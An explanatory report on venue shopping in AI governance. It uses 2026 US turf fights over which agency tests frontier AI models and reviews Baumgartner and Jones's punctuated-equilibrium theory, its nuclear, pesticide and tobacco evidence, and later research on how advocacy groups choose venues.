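# Venue shopping in AI policy: how companies, advocates and officials influence which agency handles AI

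## What a policy venue is, and which parts of the US government could handle AI

Venue shopping means steering an issue towards the institution most likely to decide it the way one wants. Political scientists have studied it since the early 1990s. It matters for AI in the United States because no single part of the government is clearly in charge of the technology. On May 5, 2026, a Commerce Department centre announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it would test unreleased AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By May 11 the department had removed the announcement from its website, as Reuters found in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). According to Washington Post reporting quoted in MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security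 aides* (2026), the department removed it because of sentiment within the White House, while officials were fighting over which part of the government should evaluate such models.

The people involved cared a good deal about whose engineers should test software for dangerous abilities.

### Venues, images and monopolies

A policy venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), a textbook chapter on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of policy change, gives government departments, congressional committees and courts as examples. State legislatures and standards bodies can also be venues. A newspaper or think tank may influence a decision, but it isn't a venue because it has no authority to make it. An institution may have authority over only part of an issue. The Commerce centre in the opening case can decide how to test a model but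 not whether the company may sell it, so it is a venue only for the testing decision.

A policy image is the way people commonly understand and discuss an issue. People can see AI as a commercial product, a safety hazard or a weapon, and each image makes a different institution seem like the obvious one to handle it. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested testing new models much as the Food and Drug Administration tests drugs. That comparison implies an agency that keeps a product off the market until someone has shown it to be safe. Within hours, according to the Post, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote publicly that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

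A policy monopoly exists when one small set of institutions controls an issue and one favourable image of it prevails. Cairney says insiders maintain the monopoly by presenting the issue as dull, technical or largely solved, which leaves most outsiders without the interest or the resources to join in. Those who are shut out can try to change the minds of the officials in charge. If that fails, they have an incentive to look for a more sympathetic audience in another institution, perhaps at another level of government. Cairney calls this search venue shopping.

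The term "venue shopping" should also cover people who like where an issue is handled and work to keep it there. A company that lobbies to leave AI testing with a friendly department is making the same calculation as a critic who wants to move it.

### Turf contests and arguments from expertise

Many fights over who should handle AI are not clearly venue shopping. In a turf contest, agencies themselves compete for a responsibility, with or without outside groups taking part. In May 2026, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* reported such a contest between Commerce officials and national security aides, which one source called a "knife fight". An agency can want a responsibility for the budget, staff or standing it brings, without having a particular view on what the decisions should be. A dispute that surfaced the following month looks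 like an example. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and allies thought Cairncross had shown too little urgency. Neither complaint, as Axios reported it, was about what rules AI companies should face.

Other people want to give the work to whoever is best at it. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued for early access for the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, because "our real computational brains" are there. He also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). People at Commerce made a similar case for their own department, citing the evaluation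 system they had built and the specialists they had hired. Someone is choosing an agency for its expertise if they would still choose it whatever it went on to decide.

In practice, the motives for preferring one agency over another are hard to separate. Commerce officials warned that moving evaluation to the intelligence agencies would discourage companies from cooperating voluntarily and make other countries see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. This could be a sincere point about what makes testing work, but an agency protecting its authority would say the same thing, and a company hoping for a lenient examiner would gladly repeat it.

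### Four conditions for venue shopping

It is reasonable to call an episode venue shopping when all of the following hold:

1. More than one body could decide the issue, or could gain the authority to decide it.
2. An actor prefers one of those bodies.
3. The preference rests at least partly on the decision the actor expects from that body.
4. The actor tries to move the issue there, or to keep it there.

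Statutes, regulations, budgets and presidential orders can usually show whether several bodies could decide an issue, and the authority they assign often overlaps. According to a June 26, 2026 letter from Sen. Budd's office, a presidential order that month gave tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays Wall Street Journal reporting that some officials thought the order was assigning a new group work that the Commerce centre already did. The definition of a venue includes bodies that could gain authority because people often fight for a venue that does not exist yet. For instance, the National Cyber Director's office proposed a large new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

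Companies, advocates and officials express their preferences for a venue in testimony, comment letters, draft bills and interviews. Federal lobbying disclosures are less useful because they list the issues a lobbyist worked on and the agencies they contacted, but not the position they took. Attempts to move an issue to another venue also tend to leave a record, such as a draft order, a lawsuit or an amendment.

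It is hard to tell why someone prefers a particular venue. Hardly anyone says they want an agency because it will be lenient, and they can nearly always give a respectable public reason instead. An agency's expertise is also linked to the verdict people expect from it. An agency whose staff break into computers for a living will know more than most about a model that can do the same, and will probably be more worried about it too, so an observer can't tell whether someone who backs that agency wants its expertise or its likely verdict. And much of the evidence from inside an administration comes from unnamed officials describing their rivals' motives.

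Private correspondence, when it becomes public, is the best evidence of why someone prefers a venue. Without it, behaviour over time is informative. If a lobby group praises an agency's expertise but seeks a different agency after an unfriendly director takes over the same staff, expertise was probably not its only reason. The Post reported that Commerce under President Trump had promoted a pro-industry strategy, and that a shift to the intelligence agencies could bring greater scrutiny of new models. This is good evidence that the choice of venue could change the decision, but it doesn't show that any particular official or company took a side for that reason.

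The deleted notice falls short on the same point. Several bodies could have done the testing, and someone had the notice removed. But The Next Web reported that staff at the centre were told to take the page down without being told why, and deleting a web page does not in itself transfer any authority. The episode is evidence of a contest over who handles AI testing, but calling it venue shopping would take more evidence about what the people behind it expected to gain.

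### The candidates in Washington and beyond

These disputes centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Commerce Department centre that tests them is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

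Two legal terms recur in this report. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell an agency how to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create a new power over private companies, and the next president can revoke it. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. If Congress preempts state AI rules, the states will largely stop being a venue for the issues the federal law covers.

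| Institution | Mission | What it can compel | Is its work normally public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISI | Measurement, voluntary standards, model testing | Almost nothing; companies take part by agreement | NIST's mostly yes; CAISI's much less since mid-2026 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce | Export controls | Licences for exports of chips, software and technology | Rules yes; notices and licences for single companies usually no |
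| NSA | Signals intelligence, cybersecurity | Security measures on national security systems; no general power over model releases | Mostly classified |
| Pentagon as buyer | Equipping the armed forces | Contract terms; can restrict a supplier as a supply-chain risk | In part |
| CISA | Security of civilian federal networks; help for infrastructure operators | Directives to civilian agencies; little from AI developers | Advisories yes; data from companies mostly no |
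| Energy Department | National laboratories, nuclear weapons, energy | Secrecy of nuclear weapons data | Open science yes; weapons work no |
| Federal Trade Commission | Consumer protection, competition | An end to unfair or deceptive practices; answers to industry studies | Complaints and orders yes; investigations no |
| White House offices | Advising the president, coordinating agencies | Little from companies directly; much from agencies through the president | Most orders yes; deliberations no |
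| Congress | Legislation, budgets, oversight | New duties for companies; preemption; testimony and documents by subpoena | Votes and most hearings yes; bargaining no |
| Courts | Deciding the cases that parties bring | Can block or uphold government action and award damages | Mostly yes |
| States | Their own laws and enforcement | Duties for companies within their reach, unless federal law preempts them | Mostly yes |

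Within the Commerce Department, CAISI knows more about frontier models, while BIS has more power over them. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, all under agreements. Some covered unreleased models, and developers frequently provided versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. On June 12, 2026, Commerce used export-control authority to send the AI company Anthropic a directive that ended public access to its most advanced models worldwide within ninety minutes, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a court filing for a nonprofit suing the government over its secrecy. A letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) identifies the rule behind the directive as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence. CAISI and BIS are therefore best treated as separate venues, since a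 company content to have CAISI test its models might well dread a notice from BIS.

No institution in the table holds a general power to license frontier models. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the federal government could use existing laws to track and license AI hardware and the creation and release of models. Their short answer was no, though they found several laws that could do part of the job. They judged that export controls were already in use and likely to be used further, and that conditions on federal contracts were reasonably likely to be used. They thought the Federal Trade Commission might help to track AI development but was unlikely to license it, and they doubted that the Atomic Energy Act would serve without new legislation. Congress wrote most of these laws for other purposes, so an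 agency that wants to use one to control AI has to argue that a model resembles, say, an export or a defence supply, which is one reason the contest over policy images has practical consequences.

The column on publicity describes normal practice, but some agencies disclosed less than that in 2026. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), though a letter from Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cites an assessment of a Chinese model that CAISI issued with its British counterpart as late as July. The June order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. In August the White House told reporters that the framework was complete but declined to disclose its contents, while reportedly acknowledging that they were not classified. The National Cyber Director's office later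 refused to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement in the nonprofit's lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. BIS, by contrast, published a binding rule on AI chips in November, which Dille (2026) covered in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Companies and advocates can read a published rule, object to it and sue over it, but only the few the government has let in know what the unpublished framework contains.

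Formal authority is also a poor guide to which agencies take part in decisions. The June order gave CISA a role, but *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the White House left the agency out of its AI task force. Experts in the article warned that the group could therefore have trouble working with infrastructure operators. Divisions between institutions can become less clear too. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November the administration picked Clayton, the intelligence chief, to run the National Cyber Director's office temporarily, which put a White House office and the spy agencies under one person.

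Different venues can treat the same company differently. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and the president were "in tune". The Pentagon's Emil Michael then said the company was still a designated supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

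## 1991 to 1995: Baumgartner and Jones's theory and the evidence behind it

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists then at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how rich and well-connected industries come to lose political fights. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the proposal for the book they published two years later, used nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco as its main examples. Each industry had enjoyed decades of friendly treatment from government, then lost much of it as people came to see the product differently and new institutions took an interest.

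### How images and venues change each other

Baumgartner and Jones argue that a policy monopoly often begins with enthusiasm for a new technology. People expect it to bring growth or independence from foreign suppliers, and Congress sets up an institution to promote it, sometimes with little opposition. The people closest to the industry then help run the policy, while everyone else approves or has no opinion and so doesn't interfere. In the second edition of *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Jones and Baumgartner (2010) noted that earlier scholars had described such closed arrangements under many names, including "iron triangles", but had seldom analysed the ideas that held them together.

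Critics who go venue shopping also promote a different image of the issue. Energy officials are the obvious people to handle a reactor seen as a source of cheap power, but environmental committees, judges and state governments have grounds to step in if it is seen as a threat to the river beside it. The critics can succeed without converting their opponents. As Jones and Baumgartner argue, once a new understanding takes hold, officials who had shown no interest in an issue begin to claim it, and the old institutions have to compete with them or give way.

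The newcomers' attention then spreads the new image. A hearing gives critics a platform and reporters a story, and a court victory makes the critics look respectable, so officials elsewhere have more reason to get involved. In the late 1960s, environmental groups that kept losing regulatory decisions in one part of the federal government appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. As *Punctuated Equilibrium* recounts, Congress responded with the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which helped open two more venues to such groups by giving them better access to the courts and preparing the way for the Environmental Protection Agency.

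This is positive feedback, in which one change makes the next more likely. Baumgartner and Jones's later chapter, *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compares it to a market where people buy a stock because its price is rising. They say most politics instead counteracts change, like a thermostat. For example, an official who favors business too much provokes consumers into backing a rival candidate, and so becomes less favorable to business.

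A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much the difference matters. Suppose each institution that takes up an issue brings in half of another one, on average. A single newcomer then leads to two in all (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the disturbance dies out. If each brings in one and a half others, the same newcomer can start a expansion that adds about five institutions in the fifth round alone, counting the newcomer as the first round. Growth stops eventually, since a government has only so many committees and courts, but by then the original institution may have lost control.

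Jones and Baumgartner think that policies often stay the same for decades without a balance between the forces for and against them. If nobody organised against a policy at the start, it may last only because a particular institution has the power to keep it in place, which political scientists call a structure-induced equilibrium. Such a policy can look very secure but have little to protect it once someone else gains jurisdiction. The theory is called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology, because it describes long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change.

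The theory also depends on the limits of human attention. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the theory's two foundations as political institutions and "boundedly rational" decision-making, meaning that people decide with limited time and information. Officials can't follow every issue, so they leave most to specialists. When they look at an issue, they tend to concentrate on one side of it. Nearly every policy has both attractive and unattractive features, so opinion can change a lot even when people learn little that is new.

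Venue shopping is different from getting more of the public involved, although critics often do both. To rouse the public, a group usually has to turn a dispute into a broad and emotional question. But a group that sues an agency for skipping a required study can keep the argument technical, because it only has to persuade a few judges. The choice of venue also affects whose skills matter. Inside contacts are valuable in private negotiations but may be useless in a televised hearing, so a weak group can sometimes beat a strong one by choosing the right venue. Jones and Baumgartner say that this happens only occasionally, and that the stronger side fights back.

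### Civilian nuclear power

Congress kept control of nuclear energy within an unusually small group of institutions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the technology under a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and allowed no private commercial use, according to a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors. In Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had exclusive jurisdiction over nuclear bills and was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to handle legislation. After a 1954 law opened the field to private companies, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and keep it safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's longer history of the years 1963 to 1971 describes this as a statutory conflict of interest.

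Nuclear power had a favourable image as well as favourable institutions. Baumgartner and Jones recall in their proposal that Americans in 1955 believed it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Supporters also promised cleaner air, new jobs and less dependence on imported oil. After the founding decisions, politicians and reporters lost interest, and the Commission, the joint committee and the industry's experts worked out the details among themselves. The arrangement lasted more than 20 years.

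Some of the first serious critics were nuclear scientists, who joined environmentalists and local activists in the late 1960s in raising doubts about safety. They could object at the public hearings the Commission held before licensing a plant. The National Environmental Policy Act gave them another way to challenge the Commission, by requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the Commission had not taken this duty seriously enough. Courts also applied the act to licensing decisions the Commission had already made. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction, and more and more congressional committees held hearings, most of them increasingly critical.

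The founding institutions did not survive this. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and separated the regulation of reactors from their promotion. *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, a law review article of the time, asked whether the commission's successor would guard the public interest. Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, often remembered as the event that finished nuclear power in the United States, can't have broken the monopoly, because it happened in March 1979. It did fix the negative image in people's minds.

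Baumgartner and Jones traced this using records that spanned decades. They used the Readers' Guide, an index of magazine articles, and the *New York Times* to measure how much coverage an issue received and whether it was favourable. Published abstracts of congressional hearings showed which committees had taken up the issue and what they focused on. They added data on regulation, a directory of associations, stock indices and "reality checks", their term for figures on how bad the underlying problem was. For nuclear power, the data broadly fit the theory. By the 1970s, negative articles had begun to outnumber positive ones, more committees had become involved, and regulation had grown stricter.

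Their 1991 article in the *Journal of Politics*, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, called the result "subsystem collapse". They define this, in a passage quoted in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, as a change in organisation that lets interests unfriendly to an industry intrude on policy in critical ways, and they add that there are degrees of collapse. The definition is useful because it covers cases where the old institution survives. An industry can lose its monopoly while its favourite agency keeps the same name and staff, if that agency now has to answer to judges and hostile committees.

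### Pesticides

Pesticide policy followed a similar course under the Department of Agriculture, the agriculture committees in Congress and the chemical industry. They presented pesticides as a way to kill harmful insects, increase exports and feed the hungry. Then, in 1957, two large insect eradication campaigns failed badly. That year the department's officials persuaded others that they could wipe out the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly all of the South from the air. In 1959 the Food and Drug Administration, which had had no say over pesticides earlier in the century, banned the sale of a crop that carried pesticide residue.

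The 1959 ban shows how a venue can change an image. Agricultural officials saw pesticides as protection for the crop, but a food safety agency treated the crop as a contaminated product, and its decision helped turn press and congressional attention towards health. By the late 1960s environmental groups had support in Congress, the courts, and federal and state agencies, and regulation increased sharply. But the failed spraying campaigns also show that images don't depend entirely on presentation, since critics would have had a much harder job if the spraying had worked.

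### How committees in Congress claim new issues

The nuclear and pesticide cases suggested that which committee handles an issue matters a great deal. *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress* (Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert, 1993), published in the *American Political Science Review*, tested this. Earlier research had shown that members of Congress try to get seats on the committees they care about, so a farming committee, for example, may fill up with supporters of farming. Most of that research compared committees at a single point in time. Jones and his co-authors followed a series of issues through congressional hearings over time.

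They found significant bias in particular committee venues, but they also found that new committees often claimed an issue when people redefined it, which explains why a biased committee doesn't always keep control. With tobacco, for example, members concerned with agriculture saw a crop that supported farmers, while members concerned with health saw a cause of disease. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium*, agriculture committees dominated congressional oversight of tobacco until the mid-1970s, when health committees began to hold more hearings than they did. The Surgeon General's report on smoking and ill-health had come out about a decade earlier, in 1964, so the view of tobacco as a cause of disease was well established before the balance of hearings changed.

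Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, examined how a committee takes over an issue that belongs to another. Strict rules determine which committee may consider a bill. A nonlegislative hearing, such as an investigation or a general inquiry, has no bill attached, so committees have much more freedom in choosing its subject. The authors therefore expected ambitious chairs to use these hearings to build a claim to future bills and to embarrass a rival committee into acting on something it would rather ignore.

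To test this, they analysed all committee hearings from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. They classified each hearing as legislative or nonlegislative, statistically tracked changes in jurisdiction over the 42 years, and interviewed committee staff. Nonlegislative hearings were particularly important in redefining issues and in helping chairs encroach on other committees' territory. Jurisdiction over legislative hearings also changed considerably, despite the strict rules.

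The interviews are valuable because a count of hearings cannot show why a chair held them. The study also adds that nonlegislative hearings are one way a committee with no power over an issue can try to become a venue for deciding it. Still, the 1995 study is not an independent check on the book, because the two share authors and the book covers all four of the study's issues. All four had also become politically prominent, so the sample would not include a chair who held hearings on an obscure subject and got nowhere.

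### Did the change of venue change the policy?

The main weakness of the nuclear case is that much else changed at the same time. Electricity companies had ordered reactors because they expected demand to grow quickly, and it didn't. Figures in the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) show that in 1974 forecasters expected summer peak demand to grow by 7.6% a year over the following decade, but it grew by only 2.9% a year through 1983. Over ten years, that is the difference between peak demand doubling and rising by about a third. Companies therefore had good reason to cancel reactors even without interference from courts or committees.

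Construction costs also rose, but this is harder to count as a separate explanation because stricter regulation and longer delays caused some of the increase. The new venues may therefore have contributed to the costs, though companies building large and unfamiliar machines might have overspent anyway. Costs and hearings would rise together in either case, so the correlation can't show whether the venues were responsible.

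France, a rough comparison, went through the same oil shocks and the same news of the Three Mile Island accident as the United States. But it cancelled only two plants and came to produce more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power, while the United States never passed 20% in the twentieth century. French critics had fewer places to challenge a reactor, which fits the theory. But France also had a single state-owned electricity company and little fuel of its own, and two countries are too few to tell these explanations apart.

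Better evidence comes from differences among American reactors. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) examines how far state governments took part in licensing each plant. An increase of one standard deviation in state participation, roughly the difference between an average case and a fairly active one, was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating licence. For a plant that would otherwise have waited ten years, that is about 11 months. The relationship grew stronger over time, and in the 1970s the more liberal states became more likely to intervene. This is consistent with opponents using an extra venue to slow reactors down, but the correlation doesn't prove it, because states may have intervened most in plants that were already in trouble. A delay of this size may have been expensive, but it looks too small to explain the end of reactor orders by itself.

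The same study found that reactors with longer reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. The additional scrutiny may therefore have made plants safer as well as delaying them, so critics' use of other venues may have done more than obstruct.

Baumgartner and Jones never claimed to have isolated the effect of a venue. In their 1991 proposal, they described the data analysis as simple, mostly trends over time, although the published book also has an appendix of regressions. The trends can show that one thing happened before another, and the "reality checks" can show whether attention rose without the problem getting worse. Neither can rule out that a third factor changed both the venue and the policy.

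Baumgartner and Jones also give a more fundamental answer in their later chapter, where they argue that institutions are effects of policy as well as causes of it. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for a change of venue that is independent of changes in the issue, because each keeps altering the other. This is a plausible description of how government works, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory fits whether the image or the venue changes first. The strongest test would be a case in which jurisdiction changed for an unrelated reason, such as a general reorganisation of committees, and the policy then changed in the direction the new committee favoured. Studies from 2000 onwards looked more directly at how groups choose venues.

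Baumgartner and Jones may also have picked issues that happened to have dramatic histories. They responded by collecting much more data. *Studying Policy Dynamics*, by Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, explains how the work on hearings and magazine articles, which had covered nine issues, grew into the Policy Agendas Project, a set of public databases. One of the project's best-known results concerns annual changes in the federal budget from 1947 to 2003. A bell curve would produce about 15 to 20 extreme values among roughly 3,300 changes, but 75 of the changes were increases of more than 160%, and the great majority were tiny. This is good evidence that policy often stays still and occasionally jumps, but it isn't evidence about venues, since a budget can triple while the same agency spends it. Baumgartner and Jones themselves wrote that a full test of their ideas would need many more studies.

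### What hearings miss about agencies

Hearings are easy to study because Congress holds them in public and keeps records. Agencies do most of their work outside hearings, through licences, rules and private conversations with companies. An agency can tighten its standards without a hearing, or leave them unchanged after many hostile ones. Baumgartner and Jones partly accounted for this by also collecting data on regulation, but the two congressional studies rely mainly on what committees did.

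The tone of hearings can also give a false impression of officials' opinions. *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, a 1983 survey published in a magazine of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted that hearings on nuclear power had multiplied and grown more critical. Yet most of the regulators and congressional leaders it covered still supported nuclear energy.

This damages the theory less than it seems to, because critics who move a decision to other officials don't need to persuade the ones who used to make it. A regulator who likes reactors must still obey a court. The support among congressional leaders is harder to reconcile with the theory, which counts Congress among the places where the negative image had won. Perhaps a few critical chairs held many of the hearings while the leadership stayed friendly, in which case a count of hearings would exaggerate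 how far Congress as a whole had turned against nuclear power.

Counts of hearings may not even show what the hearings were about. MacDonald (2023) studied one committee's nonlegislative hearings and found that, from the late 1980s, they focused less on what agencies were doing and more on policies in general. A researcher who counted every nonlegislative hearing as oversight would have missed this decline in attention to agencies. That is a reason to be cautious about using the same measure today, though it doesn't undermine the results of the 1995 study, which covers a period before the change began. An increase in hearings on AI, for example, might mean that Congress was watching the agencies closely, or that it was discussing AI without examining what the agencies did.

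### Issues with no settled owner

Nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco each had an established policy monopoly that critics could attack. The theory is less developed for issues that nobody controls. Jones and Baumgartner say that policy monopolies often fail to form over large problems on which the political parties and major social groups disagree. Each group would still like its own monopoly, which should lead to repeated attempts to create one and to jurisdictional battles with powerful interests on both sides. Advanced AI in the United States, with its competing policy images and institutions, fits this description fairly well.

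Under Baumgartner and Jones's theory, several institutions could remain in such a contest because different institutions can be receptive to different images at the same time. But public attention tends to settle on one image at a time, so an accident or a foreign rival's success could quickly shift attention to an image that favours one institution. The theory can't be used to predict which event will do this. It also doesn't depend on groups knowing where they will win, since Baumgartner and Jones later described venue shopping as often a matter of trial and error.

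The theory makes a firmer prediction about institutions that Congress creates in a burst of enthusiasm or alarm. They will probably outlast that mood and shape who takes part in policymaking for decades. Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission and the joint committee that oversaw it within about a year of the bombing of Hiroshima, and the longer-lived of the two lasted 31 years.

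## From 2000: how groups choose venues and whether the choice changes decisions

Baumgartner and Jones explained how moving an issue can help the losing side, but their early work has less on how people decide where to take it. One simple way to think about the choice is to treat each venue as a bet:

expected gain = chance of winning × value of the win − cost of entry

Groups need resources such as lawyers, staff time and technical evidence to enter a venue. The value of winning there depends on what the venue has the power to do, so a group needs to consider the venue's authority as well as whether its officials are sympathetic.

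Suppose an advocacy group wants AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before release and can take the idea to three venues. The numbers below are invented. The value of a win is the most the group would pay to get it.

| Venue and outcome | Chance of winning | Value of the win | Cost of entry | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards institute: voluntary guidance | 80% | $100,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
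| Regulator: binding rule | 30% | $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Legislature: new statute | 5% | $2,000,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |

The standards institute is easily the friendliest venue, but its guidance isn't binding, so a win there has value only because a few companies would follow the guidance anyway. The group does better at the regulator, even though it will probably lose there. The institute would be the best choice if its guidance were worth more than $262,500, a little over a quarter of the value of a binding rule. That could happen if most companies followed the guidance or their largest customers insisted on it.

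A company that opposes mandatory testing can read the same table, and it might be happy for the group to win at the institute if that kept the issue away from the regulator.

### Migration officials who moved decisions to the European level

Officials can go venue shopping too. Guiraudon (2000) used the idea in *European Integration and Migration Policy* to explain why European governments began making migration and asylum policy together in the early 1980s. Officials who wanted tighter controls faced opposition at home from national high courts, other ministries and organisations that helped migrants. In a 1999 conference version of the paper, Guiraudon describes how "law and order officials" got round these opponents by working in secretive forums, mostly between governments, where European Union (EU) institutions had only a minor role.

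Kaunert and Léonard (2012), in *The development of the EU asylum policy*, describe what the officials gained. Under the Maastricht Treaty, the European Court of Justice had no power to rule on asylum and migration. Interior ministries no longer had to compromise with the ministries for labour and social affairs. Campaign groups, which had mostly organised within single countries, found it harder to follow what was happening. The officials therefore improved their chance of winning mainly by avoiding their opponents.

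In the nuclear and pesticide cases, outsiders took an issue away from the people in charge. The officials Guiraudon studied already ran much of migration policy. They wanted fewer people to be able to stop them, and the new venue appealed to them partly because of its secrecy.

The case also helps address a doubt about whether the theory applies outside the United States. Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (2006), acknowledged that venue shopping might seem peculiarly American because the United States divides power among many institutions, but they noted that the EU had created new opportunities for it. Still, Guiraudon's explanation depends on governments having wanted restrictive policies. Kaunert and Léonard think it is too simple to suppose that all the member states wanted such policies, or that they still wanted them after years of working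 together.

### Experiment, identity and learning

A group can apply the expected-gain rule only if it has some idea of its chances. In *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, Pralle (2003) studied Canadian forest campaigners who took their cause abroad. Pralle supports Baumgartner and Jones's theory but found that venue shopping can be more experimental and less calculated than most earlier studies had suggested. A group may have to try a venue to find out how it will be received there.

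Pralle also found that groups choose venues to serve their own organisational needs and identities. For example, a group that recruits its members through protest may find it awkward to join a government advisory panel, even if the panel offers the best chance of changing the policy. It is more useful to count only policy gains in the rule's value of a win, and to accept that groups sometimes give those gains up. The value could also include new members or donations, but if it can include anything a group might want, the rule will fit whatever the group does.

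The third influence is learning. Pralle argues that groups sometimes change venue because they now understand the problem differently. Campaigners who blame logging on government permits will lobby the government, but if they come to blame foreign demand for timber, they will see foreign buyers as the obvious target. A new image of an issue can therefore change which venue campaigners prefer, as well as attract new institutions.

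Groups can also learn from each other. In *What Happens in Your State Doesn't Stay in Your State*, Jordan (2019) traced policies for and against same-sex marriage across the American states from 1993 to 2015. These policies came through legislatures, referendums, citizens' initiatives, and state and federal courts. States were more likely to use a venue that had already worked elsewhere, especially in similar states. This is good evidence that a venue's record influences which venue is chosen, but same-sex marriage was unusually prominent, and campaigners on obscure issues may have nobody to copy.

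Jordan also studied a large set of state ballot measures from 1902 to 2016, nearly half of which never spread to another state. When Jordan left out the measures that spread little or not at all, the estimated effect of learning from other states doubled. Case studies of venue shopping probably overrepresent successes too, because researchers are less likely to study a campaign that tried four venues and failed in all of them.

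### Do groups shop or specialise?

Surveys and lobbying records cover many groups, including unsuccessful ones. Holyoke, Brown and Henig (2012), in *Shopping in the political arena*, surveyed advocates in three American states who could lobby both state and local lawmakers about charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently of ordinary school districts. The advocates tended to favour lawmakers who shared their views, consistent with the expected-gain rule, but most were also drawn to any venue that was actively working on the issue.

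The second result shows that a group that stays away from a hostile venue may get a worse decision than if it had argued its case there. It therefore makes sense to lobby unfriendly officials who are about to make a decision, if only to limit the damage. The rule misses this because it assumes that a defeated group loses only the resources it used to enter the venue.

The survey also found that advocates chose the bodies that carry out policy when sympathetic elected officials could pressure those bodies. An agency's own opinions may therefore matter less to a lobbyist than who controls its budget or oversees it.

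Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization?*, studied nonprofit organisations that take part in policymaking, most of which don't think of themselves as advocacy groups. These organisations approached both legislatures and executives, and both elected officials and civil servants, but tended to stick to one level of government (local, state or federal). The area an organisation served and the source of its revenue predicted which venues it approached, while its age, capacity and structure generally didn't. In the charter-school survey, a lack of resources limited how many venues advocates approached. The two findings are compatible, since resources could limit the number of venues a group uses without determining which ones it prefers.

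Many groups don't have to choose a single venue. *Business as usual* (Boehmke, Gailmard and Patty 2013) used federal and state data to compare lobbying registrations for the legislative and administrative branches. The vast majority of groups lobbied the legislature, and a large proportion also lobbied agencies. The imbalances between different kinds of interest in legislative lobbying also appeared in agency lobbying. This is evidence against the idea that a weak group can escape a stronger rival simply by changing venue, although an average can obscure the occasional wins by weaker groups that Baumgartner and Jones had in mind.

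The pattern may differ in Europe. *Shop till you drop?* (Pakull, Marshall and Bernhagen, 2020) analysed survey responses from more than 700 European associations and found that the mix of business and other groups seeking access varied across EU venues. If so, moving an issue between EU institutions could change which interests officials hear from most.

### Bank supervisors who take turns

None of these surveys can establish whether the venue changes the decision. A better test would have different officials judge the same case under the same rules, with nobody choosing which official gets it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found something close to this in American banking, where responsibility moves between agencies for reasons unrelated to the issue. The history of nuclear power couldn't provide such a test.

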